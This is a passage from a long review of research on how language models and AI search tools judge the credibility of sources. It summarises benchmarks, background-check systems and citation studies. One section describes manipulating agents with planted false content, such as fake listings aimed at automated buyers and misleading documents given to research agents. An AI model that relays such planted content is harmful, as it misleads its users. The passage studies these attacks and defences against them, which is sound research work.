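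Gemini's intermediate steps show how this can happen. In one case it had a Wikipedia article and a piece of fan fiction about an invented agency. It wrote that fan fiction is creative writing and "not a factual source", and that it would use the story only if something else confirmed it. Nothing did, but its draft still said the agency might run grant programmes, an idea that came only from the story. The final summary named the story's "Climate Resilience Grant Program".

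Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that reasoning helps because a model that has written down its assessment of a source can use that assessment when it answers. The example is consistent with this, but it also shows that a written warning can lose its effect as the text gets longer. Ahdritz and Kleiman trace the underlying problem to how language models are trained. Models first learn from an enormous amount of text, usually without labels showing where each document came from, so they have little opportunity to learn that an encyclopedia should be treated differently from a story. One possible remedy is to include web addresses in this training.

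In a second experiment, Ahdritz and Kleiman paired 413 Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, and inserted a trivial contradiction into each pair, such as the colour of somebody's shirt. Most models did worse than on the invented documents. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 20% to 29%, and Gemini's from 9% to 24%. One reason may be that two news articles look more alike than a newspaper article and a 4chan post. If so, the models had partly been judging the invented documents by style.

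Most of Gemini's errors in this experiment were abstentions. When asked to explain, it typically answered that the Reuters article was more trustworthy but that the documents conflicted. Ahdritz and Kleiman count these abstentions as another failure to act on a judgement. Abstaining is a much milder failure than repeating the wrong colour, and a user who can't check either article might even prefer it.

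Wan and colleagues had found a similar gap. When they asked models to rate how convincing passages were on a scale from 1 to 5, the ratings had little to do with which passages their answers agreed with. In the civics study, students' self-reports were no better a guide to what they did. An overseer who asks a model whether 4chan is reliable will probably get a sensible answer, but still won't know whether the model's last report relied on 4chan.

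All of the SMeL scores come from models available in early 2025. The major developers have since released several newer generations, which appear to have no published SMeL scores, so the table may not reflect how current models perform. Researchers have run related experiments on later models. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on conflicting numerical estimates in a group conversation. It varied how one source presented its estimate and how many of the other sources agreed with it.

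That experiment also uses a finer measure than right or wrong. If *a* is one source's estimate, *c* the average of the sources that disagree with it and *y* the model's answer, the model's reliance on the first source is

*(y − c) / (a − c)*

Suppose one source estimates a cost at £200 and the others average £100. A model that answers £100 scores 0, one that answers £200 scores 1, and one that answers £130 scores 0.3. This score can detect a source that moves the answer only part of the way towards its own estimate, which a test with only two possible answers would miss.

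### Governments, newspapers and people

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether language models prefer some kinds of source over others. Because models may have learned biases about particular sources, such as Reuters or Reddit, the study used invented sources as well as invented facts. It covered 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families.

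Schuster and colleagues showed each model two versions of a table about a fictional person, building or organisation, which differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and had it choose between them. The sources were made-up newspapers, government agencies, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. The effect of the sources is the change in the probability that the model gave to version A when sources were added to both tables. If a model gives version A a probability of 50% without sources and 70% when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a private individual, the effect is 20 percentage points in the agency's favour.

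The models largely agreed in their rankings, with government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them preferred a table with a source to one without. They also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

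Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source they would rate as more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was significant and in the same direction as the one in the experiment, and it was mostly stronger. In 38, the two significantly contradicted each other. The gap between stated and demonstrated preferences is narrower than the one Wan and colleagues found, perhaps because it is easier to compare an agency with a stranger than to rate an argument. It also differs in kind from the gap in the SMeL Test, because here the models usually acted on their stated preferences, though less strongly than they stated them.

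Giving the models a third option, "Can't be answered", changed little. Most of them rarely chose it, even though two equally plausible tables from invented sources gave them little basis for an answer.

### The same table twice

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether models count sources or copies. They set a table from a government agency, the models' favourite source, against a claim from social media, their least favourite. The social media claim came in three forms:

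| Social media side | Users | Copies of the table | Average shift | Whom the models sided with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One table naming two users | 2 | 1 | 6 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from different users | 2 | 2 | 34 points | Social media |
| The same table twice from one user | 1 | 2 | 30 points | Social media |

The first and third rows show that repetition by the same user moved the models more than agreement from a second user. A second user may be an independent source, whereas a second copy from the same user only repeats the first and should add nothing. Yet the second user moved the models by 6 points and the second copy by 30, which was enough to overturn their preference for the government.

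A claim copied across eight websites is therefore likely to influence such a model about as much as eight independent reports would, or at least much more than it should. This is a serious problem for search agents because search results are full of copies, and anyone who wants to spread a claim can easily make more.

Schuster and colleagues instructed the models to assess the credibility of the sources and told them that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the influence of repetition, but in most cases the models still didn't return to their original ranking.

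Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues took one of the smallest models, Gemma 3 4B, and trained a copy of it to give the same answers with repetition as the original had given without it. The training minimised

*0.2 × D(original, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original, copy with repetition)*

where *D* measures how far the copy's answer probabilities are from those of the original, which in both terms saw each table only once. The first term keeps the copy's preferences between sources as they were, and the second teaches it to ignore the repeated table.

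Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 79% when a government table was set against a repeated table without a source. The model kept 73% of its original preference for the government table. The training examples had involved only newspapers and private individuals, so the effect extended to kinds of source outside the training examples.

This is a promising result, but a model can ignore repetition without recognising when sources are independent. If two newspapers each sent a reporter to look for the Employment Policies Institute's office and both found nothing, a reader should be more confident than after one visit. A model that has learned to disregard the second article loses this evidence. To know whether the second article counts, the model would have to find out where each newspaper got the story. Later in 2026, researchers began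 to train search agents against copied claims with this in mind.

The experiment's format was also narrow, because the models had to answer immediately, without reasoning, and the contradictory facts came in tidy tables. Reasoning models might notice that two tables are identical. They did much better at resolving contradictions in the SMeL Test, so it would be worth running the repetition test on them too.

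### When a familiar name is enough

A model that prefers *Britannica* to fan fiction has read the label and remembered something about it. It hasn't looked up what anybody else has published about the source, so this is not lateral reading. In these experiments it could not have been, because the models received a fixed set of documents and had no way to search. (Which pages live assistants choose to cite is a separate question.)

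But the preference has some basis. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate news outlets, and the models could rate most of them. Their training text presumably contains a good deal of what people have written about large newspapers, so their ratings can draw on other people's opinions of an outlet, as lateral reading does. Human experts rely on memory in the same way, since checking would never end if every check required another. When Checker D confirmed who had paid for the California lawsuit, she opened the *Washington Post* without first investigating it.

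Relying on a known name is sensible when the model has accurate information about the source's record, the page is really on that source's site, and the source is usually right about that kind of question. The model's information may be outdated if an outlet has changed owners since training, and even a good newspaper can repeat someone else's mistake, so it is still worth finding the primary source for an important claim.

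The shortcut fails when a name only sounds familiar. The newspapers and agencies in *Whose Facts Win?* were invented, so the models could not have known anything about their records. The models preferred these sources because their names sounded like those of real newspapers and agencies. Students made the same mistake when they trusted a .org address. If the ticket seller started a blog called the *Lisbon Herald* and praised the refund there, a model with this habit would probably trust the blog too much. A single search for the blog's name might turn up no mention of it anywhere else.

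Schuster and colleagues warn that no fixed ranking of sources is right in every context, since lobbyists can capture institutions and individuals sometimes know better. A government register can confirm that the ticket seller's company exists, but customers are the ones who know whether the refunds arrive.

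## Systems that investigate a source for the reader or the model, 2023 to 2026

The models in the previous section could not look up who had written their documents. Since 2023, researchers have built systems that look this up and pass what they find to a reader or another model. Zhang and Pradeep described an early one, ReadProbe, in *READPROBE* (2023).

A ReadProbe user pastes in a claim or an article of up to 2,000 words. A GPT model writes five questions that the text raises but doesn't answer, each worded to work as a standalone search query. The software sends each question to Bing, takes the top three pages, splits them into 256-word passages and keeps the two passages per page that best match the question. The model then writes an answer of at most 100 words, with a citation for every sentence.

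In the demonstration, the text claimed that vaccines contain microchips and urged people to resist future vaccines against cancer and heart disease. The answers reported a lack of evidence that vaccines were killing young people, rejected the microchip claim, and explained how mRNA vaccines work. This would help a worried reader, but ReadProbe doesn't investigate the pages it relies on. Its instructions are the opposite of click restraint because they require the model to cite every page at least once, even if one of Bing's top three results is a bad page.

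Zhang and Pradeep received very positive feedback in a pilot, but note that only a large study with a control group could show that the tool helps people evaluate information.

### Deciding what to ask

The questions a system like this asks limit how good it can be. For the doctoral thesis *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness* (University of Waterloo, 2026), Zhang first studied the questions people ask. Sixteen university students and staff read three news articles and noted what they would need to know to judge them. They then watched a seven-minute video on lateral reading and did the same for three more articles. After the video, they asked about a source's credibility 105 times, up from 23, and asked for other viewpoints 21 times, up from 4. The study had no control group, so practice may explain some of the increase.

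Many questions were requests for background. One reader of an article about Hunter Biden's laptop asked what the scandal was. A reader who doesn't know that can hardly judge the article, and a system that only checks claims would not help.

Zhang and two Waterloo colleagues then turned the problem into a shared task at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams run their systems on the same material and trained assessors judge the results. In the 2024 Lateral Reading Track, each system took a news article and produced a ranked list of ten questions that a careful reader should look into. In a second task, systems took questions and searched for documents that would help answer them. The assessors wrote their own questions about each article before seeing any from the systems. They then graded the systems' questions on how useful they were for judging the article's trustworthiness,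 and the documents on relevance.

Finding documents was easier than writing good questions, which even the best language models of the time did not do consistently. They did worse when the important problem was not visible in the text, and better on articles that named many experts and organisations, because it is easy to ask whether a quoted person is biased.

An example from the assessors' guidelines for the following year helps explain this. In an opinion piece in *The Spectator*, Steve Milloy wrote that Canadian government data show wildfires declining since 1980. Anyone might ask who Milloy is, and a search shows that he has long-standing financial ties to oil companies. Fewer people would think to ask about the area burned, which has risen along with the number of people displaced, though the number of fires may have fallen. That question is most likely to occur to someone who has already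 started looking at the data.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the assessors' questions with those from language models. The models' lists resembled one another more than the assessors' lists did, and the two groups' questions overlapped little. Pooling questions from several models would therefore probably add less variety than asking several people.

### Scoring a report against an expert's research

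The 2025 successor, DRAGUN (Detection, Retrieval, and Augmented Generation for Understanding News), kept the question task, but the main task became writing a short, cited report on what readers should know before deciding whether to trust an article. This time, assessors spent several hours researching each article on the open web, then wrote a rubric of questions with short answers and weighted each question by importance.

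A system's list of questions earns credit for each rubric question it covers:

*coverage = weight of the rubric questions covered / total weight of the rubric questions*

Suppose a rubric for Milloy's article gives three points each to the questions about Milloy and the fire statistics, and one point each to questions about the magazine, climate research and the health effects of smoke. A system whose questions cover only Milloy and the magazine gets 4 of the 9 points, or 44%. For each report, assessors recorded which of the rubric's answers it supported and which it contradicted.

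Scoring how much of a weighted rubric a system covers improves on grading questions one by one, because ten sensible questions can still miss the most important one. The best system covered about a third of the weighted questions on average. Zhang takes this as evidence that systems don't yet share experts' priorities. That is probably right, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of one expert's rubric a second expert would cover. The assessors' questions varied considerably in 2024, so a second expert would probably also fall well short of 100%.

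Zhang built a strong baseline system for other teams to start from. It imitates a lateral reader by repeatedly writing queries, retrieving passages and checking whether it has enough information. This should help with questions like the one about the area burned, since the system can use what it retrieves to write its next query. Zhang also released an automatic judge that applies the assessors' rubrics to new systems, and it ranked the original entries much as the assessors had.

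The reports deliberately give no verdict. Zhang argues that an article contains many claims, quotations and editorial choices, so a single label would hide what readers need to see. Leaving out a verdict respects the reader's judgement, but a reader who shares Milloy's doubts about climate science might trust him more after learning about his record. A report could also get a perfect TREC score without helping anyone judge articles better, because the scores only compare reports with an expert's research.

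### A background check for the model

A search agent also has to decide whom to believe, and it may have no human reader at that point. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, reported that a popular search chatbot had denied war crimes after relying on Syrian state news. He proposed giving models a media background check, a short text about an outlet's owners, funding, political leanings and failed fact-checks. His system works in five steps:

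1. A language model writes down what it remembers about the outlet.
2. Software runs seven Google searches about different aspects of the outlet and collects the top 30 results for each.
3. A smaller model looks for a short answer in each result, such as the name of the owner.
4. The language model adds these answers to the background check one at a time.
5. The model that has to answer the user's question receives the background check together with the outlet's article.

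To evaluate the first four steps, Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 background checks written by volunteers at Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that reviews news outlets, and set aside 1,000 for testing. The main measure was fact recall, the share of facts in the volunteers' version that the generated version also contained. GPT-3.5 recalled 22.7% from memory and 26.1% with search. For a small Llama 3 model, search raised recall from 24.4% to 25.1%.

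Search improved results by 3.4 and 0.7 percentage points, too little to support Schlichtkrull's claim that it "greatly improves performance". The low totals are partly due to the test. The scoring is so noisy that the volunteers' own checks reached only 84% when compared with themselves. Schlichtkrull also excluded Media Bias/Fact Check and any site linking to it from the search results, though a real system could read them. In ten cases that he examined by hand, the most common omission was a name, such as the editor's, but the omission of three failed fact-checks matters more.

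Newer models have not done much better. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) tested eight models on 200 of the same outlets, using a fixed collection of 21,921 web documents so that other researchers could repeat the test. No model recalled as much as 30% of the facts. GPT-5 mini recalled 24.8% from memory and 27.8% with the documents, about the same as much older models. It made fewer mistakes than the other models, contradicting the volunteers on about 5% of facts, compared with 7% to 11% for the others.

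Local news outlets were a particular problem. Two of the researchers rated a sample of the generated checks, and 71% of those for local outlets scored at most 1 out of 3 for informativeness. The check for *The Jackson Sun* included the statement that there was no public record of the paper failing fact-checks. This may well be true, but it is very weak evidence that the paper is reliable. Suppose 1 in 100 reliable local papers and 3 in 100 unreliable ones have failed a fact-check. A clean record then has a likelihood ratio of 99/97, or about 1.02. For the ticket sites in the first section, finding no bad report had a ratio of 1.39, because buyers had more often complained about the bad sites.

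Models can also make a check contradict itself when they update it. To avoid losing information, Nichols and colleagues told the models not to remove earlier points. As a result, one check of a Boston television station first listed no notable failed fact-checks and later described the station as an outlet that had distorted facts.

### Does the check help?

Schlichtkrull tested the background checks on 11 researchers in language technology. Each answered ten questions about controversial subjects or known misinformation, using two web pages that disagreed. They rated the difficulty of deciding which page to trust at 1.95 with a check and 2.88 without one, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). Some of those without a check searched for the same information themselves, which is work a check would have saved them.

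This measures how hard the decision felt, not whether it was correct. An inaccurate check stated confidently could make the decision feel just as easy.

In a second test, GPT-4 answered each question from a single web page, once with a background check of the source and once without. The 11 researchers each compared 20 pairs of answers. Across the 220 comparisons, they preferred the answer with the check 165 times and the one without it 26 times, and found them equally good 29 times. They also rated the answers with checks as less misleading, at 1.57 against 2.58 out of 5.

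The benefit for understanding the topic is less clear. Here 69 judgements favoured the answer with the check, 56 favoured the other, and 95 were ties. Schlichtkrull calls the advantage significant, but if the 125 judgements that weren't ties were coin tosses, a split at least this uneven would happen more than a quarter of the time.

The strong overall preference is more convincing, although researchers who work on fact-checking and similar problems may like caveats about sources more than most users do. GPT-4 also had only one page to work from, whereas a search agent that learned the page was unreliable could look for a better one.

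### False content without instructions

Schlichtkrull's *Attacks by Content* treats this as a security problem. Filters for hidden instructions don't catch false statements such as the ticket seller's refund promise, and developers can't train a model to ignore information altogether, because models are used to find it. Persuadability is "a feature, not a bug", he writes, so an agent needs some way to tell when it should be persuaded.

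People have already tried to fool software in this way. Schlichtkrull cites a report from early 2025 that people posted fake eBay listings for a scarce graphics card to trick automated buyers. The listings carried warnings to keep human shoppers away. He expects more of this as agents become common, partly because people may feel less guilty about cheating a machine.

To test how vulnerable models were, he wrote 60 scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 4. In each, a research agent has found a misleading document and must decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. He then added a sentence refuting the document, a critical background check of its source, or both. The table shows how often models included the document. The averages cover all 19 models, which were available by mid-2025.

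| What the model received | Average | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document only | 88% | 62% | 90% | 98% |
| With a fact-check | 39% | 15% | 45% | 77% |
| With a background check | 15% | 2% | 25% | 38% |
| With both | 5% | 0% | 7% | 32% |

Most models used outside evidence well when they received it. This is encouraging because models in the SMeL Test often identified a bad source and used it anyway. An explicit warning about a specific source may be harder to overlook than a label such as "fan fiction".

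The background checks worked better than the fact-checks, which seems to support Aslett's advice to check the source instead of the claim, but the comparison depends on how strongly Schlichtkrull worded each. He also wrote the checks to be correct, whereas an agent would have to produce its own. The background checks generated in the earlier tests contained less than 30% of the facts in the volunteers' versions. He acknowledges a similar problem with fact-checks, since the best automated systems get only 60% to 65% of real claims right.

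All 60 documents were misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, rejected every document that came with a background check. It may have responded to what the warnings said, or it may reject any source that somebody criticises. In the second case, a dishonest ticket seller could get an honest competitor excluded by publishing a bad review. To distinguish the two explanations, a test would need to include honest sources that have been unfairly criticised.

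Fake charities were the hardest case. Without extra evidence, the models relayed more than 99% of the documents about them. Outside checks may help less here than elsewhere, because people give most generously just after a disaster, before anyone has had time to write about a new charity. An agent that finds nothing could recommend an established charity instead.

### Sorting sources before opening them

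Anyone with an AI search tool can now request something like a background check on a source. In *Look before you leap*, Caulfield advises readers to have such a tool sort and describe the available sources before they open any. The post appears to date from late March or early April 2026. It refers to another post from the same week, and in *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)* Caulfield mentions speaking the day before at an event for Canadian teachers, which Education News Canada's *National Day of Learning* (2026) dates to 28 March.

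Caulfield argues that people meet most unfamiliar sites through search, where the usual problem is relevance rather than reliability. A search for "vitamin K eczema" returns blogs, research papers, product sites and Reddit posts, each relevant to some readers. Someone who wants medical advice may not notice that they have landed on the blog of a company that sells skin cream, and so, he writes, they stay when they should have left. Much of the original SIFT aimed to help people notice what kind of site they had reached.

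With an AI search tool, the reader can ask for a table of opinions from reputable medical associations and eczema experts, with links, or ask whether a journal is well respected before opening it. This is click restraint with much more information than a title and a snippet, and it needs less prior knowledge than the fact-checkers had.

In *A SIFT Rebuild*, Caulfield says he also changed his advice because posts on social media often have no source worth checking. He had studied what people saw on Twitter during three days after the October 2023 attack on Israel. Relevant posts from the six most followed news organisations had 112 million views, while those from seven popular accounts that existed only on Twitter, and mostly named no sources, had 1.6 billion. Investigating such an account is like asking the mailman about the oil industry because he delivered a leaflet about it. Caulfield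 now recommends always starting with the claim.

This is nearly the opposite of Aslett's advice, but the two concern different cases. Participants in Aslett's experiments read articles from outlets they could have looked up. With an anonymous video, there may be nothing to look up except the claim. It is less clear why a reader who has the name of an unfamiliar outlet should put off checking it.

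Caulfield's draft of "SIFT for AI" has four moves. The reader puts the claim into the tool, asks about the evidence, asks for better sources, and then tracks the claim down by opening the links. The draft builds partly on work funded in 2025 by Google, which runs an AI search service. Caulfield denies that the money influenced him.

### Who checks the summary?

The reader now depends on a summary whose sources also need checking. If the tool lists "reputable" associations, the model has decided which ones are reputable. The models in the previous section favoured invented agencies with official-sounding names and gave too much weight to repeated claims. Asking the same model whether a journal is respected doesn't provide an independent opinion. A reader who looks only at the table also won't see what the tool left out.

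Schlichtkrull concedes that background checks also have this problem, because they come from web pages and a model's memory, which may be wrong, and checking those would require further checks. He concludes, much as Levy did about people, that a background check can establish trust only if the user already trusts some sources. He suggests letting users expand any part of a check that they doubt.

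Caulfield's answer is his fourth move, which he summarises as "Get out of the LLM to check the LLM." *SIFT for AI* describes a class exercise on whether a study shows that chocolate improves memory. Participants follow a link from the AI's answer to a news page, and from there to the study. The study's highlights mention flavanols, compounds found in cocoa, but don't mention chocolate. Caulfield doesn't expect people to do this every time. *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* says that readers can stop early, but should go further if the stakes are high or they plan to share the claim.

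Opening the link shows only whether the tool reported the page correctly. To judge the page itself, the reader needs to look up its source outside the tool. Doing this for the one or two sources the answer depends on would take a couple of minutes and meet much of the objection.

Caulfield writes that he would like to test the draft but lacks the resources. A good test would randomly assign people either to ask for a table of sources first or to search and read laterally in the usual way. Both groups would need questions whose search results include both honest sites and well-disguised commercial ones. Researchers could compare how well the groups told the two kinds of site apart and count how many of the tool's descriptions were wrong. The test should include some little-known sources, because readers most need help with those and the background checks in *MEDIAREF* offered the least about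 them.

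## How AI search systems choose sources on the open web, 2025 and 2026

Someone who asks an AI tool for a table of good sources depends on what the tool finds. The SMeL Test and similar experiments can't show how well tools find sources, because the researchers chose the documents. A live system writes its own queries, which can lead to unreliable pages, as the query "engineered famine" did for many people. Since 2025, several research groups have recorded which pages live systems cite and scored them for quality. Thousands of pages are too many to investigate by hand, so the groups used lists of rated websites or an AI judge, both of which have trouble with little-known sources.

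### Four assistants and 100 claims

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims from published fact-checks. The claims covered health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local stories from various countries. One claim was that coughing loudly may help during a heart attack. Each assistant received every claim in six versions, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from a user who already believed it.

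Vykopal and colleagues scored the answers by looking up every cited site on Media Bias/Fact Check, whose reviews Schlichtkrull had used to evaluate background checks. For some of the sites without a rating there, they used their own rules, such as counting government sites as credible and social media as mixed.

| Assistant | Sources per answer | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Answers citing a disinformation site |
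|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6 | 86% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80% | 1.1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71% | 2.0% | 15% |

The shares of non-credible sources are low, but the task was easier than it might have been because professionals had already checked every claim. About 89% of the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site. Vykopal and colleagues reworded the claims to make the original fact-checks harder to find, but a good search engine can match a paraphrase. An assistant would have less help from existing fact-checks with a new rumour. GPT-5 also cites more than three times as many sources per answer as Perplexity, which gives it more chances to include a non-credible one.

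A ratings list doesn't cover every site. The main text of the paper says that the calculation leaves out unrated sites, but the formula in its appendix treats them like sites with a mixed record. If an assistant cites six credible sites, one mixed site and three unrated ones, its credibility rate is 86% under the first rule and 60% under the second. Qwen Chat cited the largest share of unrated sites, so its score is the most sensitive to the choice of rule. Under either rule, the score doesn't measure the quality of the unrated sites.

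An answer may have good reason to cite a bad site, such as linking to a propaganda page to show where a false story began. In answers about the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. To see whether the answers relied on such pages, Vykopal and colleagues had a language model split each answer into single statements and compare them with the cited pages. Non-credible sources supported between 0.1% and 1.4% of the statements. Qwen Chat rarely cited such sources, but when it did, they supported about 60% of the factual statements in the answer. These failures are rare, so they barely affect the average over all answers, but they are serious for the users who get them.

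GPT-4o gave slightly worse sources to users who believed the claim (2.7% non-credible) than to users who wanted to check it (1.8%). The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. GPT-5 switched to a slower reasoning mode in 58 of its 600 conversations, and 86% of its sources in those were credible, compared with 70% in the rest. But the system determined when to switch, so it may have switched on claims for which better sources existed.

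### An AI judge that stays on the page

An AI judge can score any page, including those from sites nobody has rated. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one to grade 3,996 sources from 12 systems. Eight were language models with search, one was ordinary Google search, and three (Exa, Tavily and Gensee) were search tools built for AI. All 12 received the same 100 questions, which ranged from shopping requests to debates.

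The judge gave each page 1 to 5 points for each of eight qualities: relevance, factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness, author accountability, owner accountability, domain authority, and clear layout. The overall score, out of 100, weights the first three 1.5 times as heavily as the others. GPT-5 came first with 89.1, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 83.4. The other ten scores were within four points of one another. Google's top five results came seventh with 79.9, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and Perplexity.

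By this measure, GPT-5 had the best sources of 12 systems and Perplexity ranked tenth. By the previous measure, GPT-5 had the least credible sources of four systems and Perplexity ranked first. The two studies differed in their questions and in the version of Perplexity they tested, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, anyone who reads that one assistant has "better sources" than another should ask what the researchers measured.

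SourceBench's judge scores each page from its text and metadata, and the judge's instructions mention no outside search. Under those instructions, an author gets full marks for a name and a biography with credentials, and an owner for a street address, a phone number and clear information about the leadership. Claims score highest for accuracy if they cite primary sources, and a clinical tone earns the top score for objectivity. Any .gov or .edu address automatically gets 5 for authority.

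This is close to having a machine fill in the CRAAP test. The judge may recognise famous sites from its training, but it reads unfamiliar ones vertically. The American College of Pediatricians' article on bullying, with its long reference list and no banner advertisements, would probably have scored well on several of these scales. The rubric gives the lowest mark to sites that conceal their owners, but a judge that never leaves a page can hardly tell that a respectable-looking institute belongs to a public relations firm.

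Jin and colleagues checked the judge against two graduate students who had graded 45 pages. Its average error ranged from 0.37 points for accuracy to 0.91 for freshness. The judge's worked examples seem to come from the same 45 pages, so its errors on new pages may be larger. More importantly, the students used the same rubric as the judge, so their agreement shows that the judge applies the rubric much as a person would, but not that high-scoring pages are reliable.

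One of the researchers also works for GenseeAI, whose search tool came third. In a further experiment, the sources found by a DeepSeek model without reasoning scored 76.0 points with Gensee, while those found by a DeepSeek reasoning model scored 75.8 with Tavily. Jin and colleagues conclude that good search can substitute for reasoning and even outperform it. But a gap of 0.2 points is too small to show that search outperforms reasoning, and the reasoning model scored lower with Gensee (74.1) than with Tavily. The choice of search tool does seem to matter for the model without reasoning, which scored only 70.1 with Tavily.

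### Does searching make answers more accurate?

Better sources are useful only if they lead to better answers. For *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots, mostly about sensitive subjects such as health, money and the law. They gave the questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with and without web search. For factual questions, an automatic checker split the answers into claims and searched Google for evidence on each.

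Search made little difference to factuality scores. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.890 to 0.896, Claude's fell from 0.878 to 0.852, and Gemini's rose from 0.867 to 0.916, the only statistically significant improvement. The significance test covered only improvements, so it doesn't show whether Claude's decline was real. One likely reason for the small effect is that the questions date from 2025 or earlier, so recent models may have been able to answer many of them without search. Search should help more with this week's news. The checker could also make mistakes, since it depends on Google results and on another language model's interpretation of them.

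Ceron and colleagues also scored the sources with Media Bias/Fact Check. On factual questions, 77% of GPT-5.4's rated sources were highly credible, compared with 67% of Claude's and 63% of Gemini's. But these percentages cover a small part of what the models retrieved. The calculation first excludes blogs, social media, charities and commercial sites, then any remaining site without a rating. By the paper's counts, this leaves about 8,000 of some 56,000 retrieved sources, or 14%. For Gemini's answers to questions that called for analysis or advice, it leaves only 7%.

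The seller of the £100 ticket runs a commercial site, so a model could cite it in every answer about flights to Lisbon without changing the model's credibility score. Ratings of news outlets are a sensible tool for studying news, but many questions about health and money lead people to companies that want to sell them something.

WildSEEK also measures how widely a model spreads its citations. If *p* is the share of citations that go to a given site and *D* is the number of different sites, the evenness score is

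*J = −Σ p ln p / ln D*

A model scores 1 if it cites all its sites equally often, and closer to 0 if it relies on a few of them. On factual questions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.867 with 802 different sites, while Claude scored 0.896 with 5,844. Ceron and colleagues treat higher diversity as better because it exposes users to more perspectives. But a high score doesn't show that the sites are independent. A model that cited only the forty travel blogs that had copied the seller's press release, once each, would score 1 while relying on a single source.

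### Choosing the sources in advance

If models are poor judges of sources, developers could give them a collection vetted by experts. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with reasoning and live search. The researchers gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. The models had to predict which of PolitiFact's six labels each claim had received, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they lacked enough information.

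The main measure was the F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of claims given a label that deserved it, and recall is the share of claims deserving a label that received it:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

DeVerna and colleagues averaged this score over the six labels, and a perfect score is 1. The curated collection contained 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's articles. For each claim, software found the most similar summaries and gave them to the model. The table shows results with six summaries per claim.

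| Model | Alone | With web search | With curated summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

In a study of chatbot fact-checking, reasoning models scored only about 0.06 higher on average than comparable models without reasoning. Search greatly helped OpenAI's models but did not help Google's. Gemini 2.0 Flash cited a web page in just 14 of its 6,137 answers with search, while GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers. According to Stanford's summary of the study, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the ratings company NewsGuard considers nearly 99% of the cited sources generally credible.

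The low scores without help understate how well the models recognise falsehoods. "False" and "Pants on Fire" differ only in whether the claim is also ridiculous, so a model can recognise a falsehood and still choose the wrong label. Even the best combination, GPT-4o with both search and summaries, missed 36% of the "Pants on Fire" claims.

Curated evidence produced an average gain of 233%, but every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the six summaries included the one for the claim in question 98% of the time. The models mostly had to find the matching summary and copy its label. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is access to the right information, not how models reason about it. That may well be true, but this experiment barely tested their reasoning about evidence. A version that removed the verdicts and kept the evidence would have been more informative.

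The collection has practical advantages, though. PolitiFact's journalists had already investigated each claim, so a model that relies on their work doesn't need to repeat it. Outsiders can't add a page to the collection by pushing it up the search rankings. An overseer can inspect a fixed list of sources much more easily than the open web. The cheap GPT-4o mini also did almost as well with the summaries as GPT-4o did.

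The cost appears when a question falls outside the collection. GPT-4o chose the right label for 27% of claims alone and 86% with the summaries. If a collection covers a share *c* of users' questions, and the model does no better than before on the rest, its overall accuracy is roughly

*0.86c + 0.27(1 − c)*

A collection that covers 30% of questions would get only 45% right. GPT-4o with live search got 77% right, and a collection would need to cover about 85% of questions to match it. The comparison is a little unfair to the collection, because live search often succeeded by finding the same PolitiFact articles. But the collection covered nearly everything in the study, so its advantage there may not carry over to ordinary use.

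One compromise is to consult the collection first and search the web when the collection has no answer. This works only if the system can detect that nothing in the collection fits. DeVerna and colleagues told the models to answer "Not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant, but the models often gave a verdict anyway, and they sometimes abstained when they had been given the right summary. All 15 models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be better at this.

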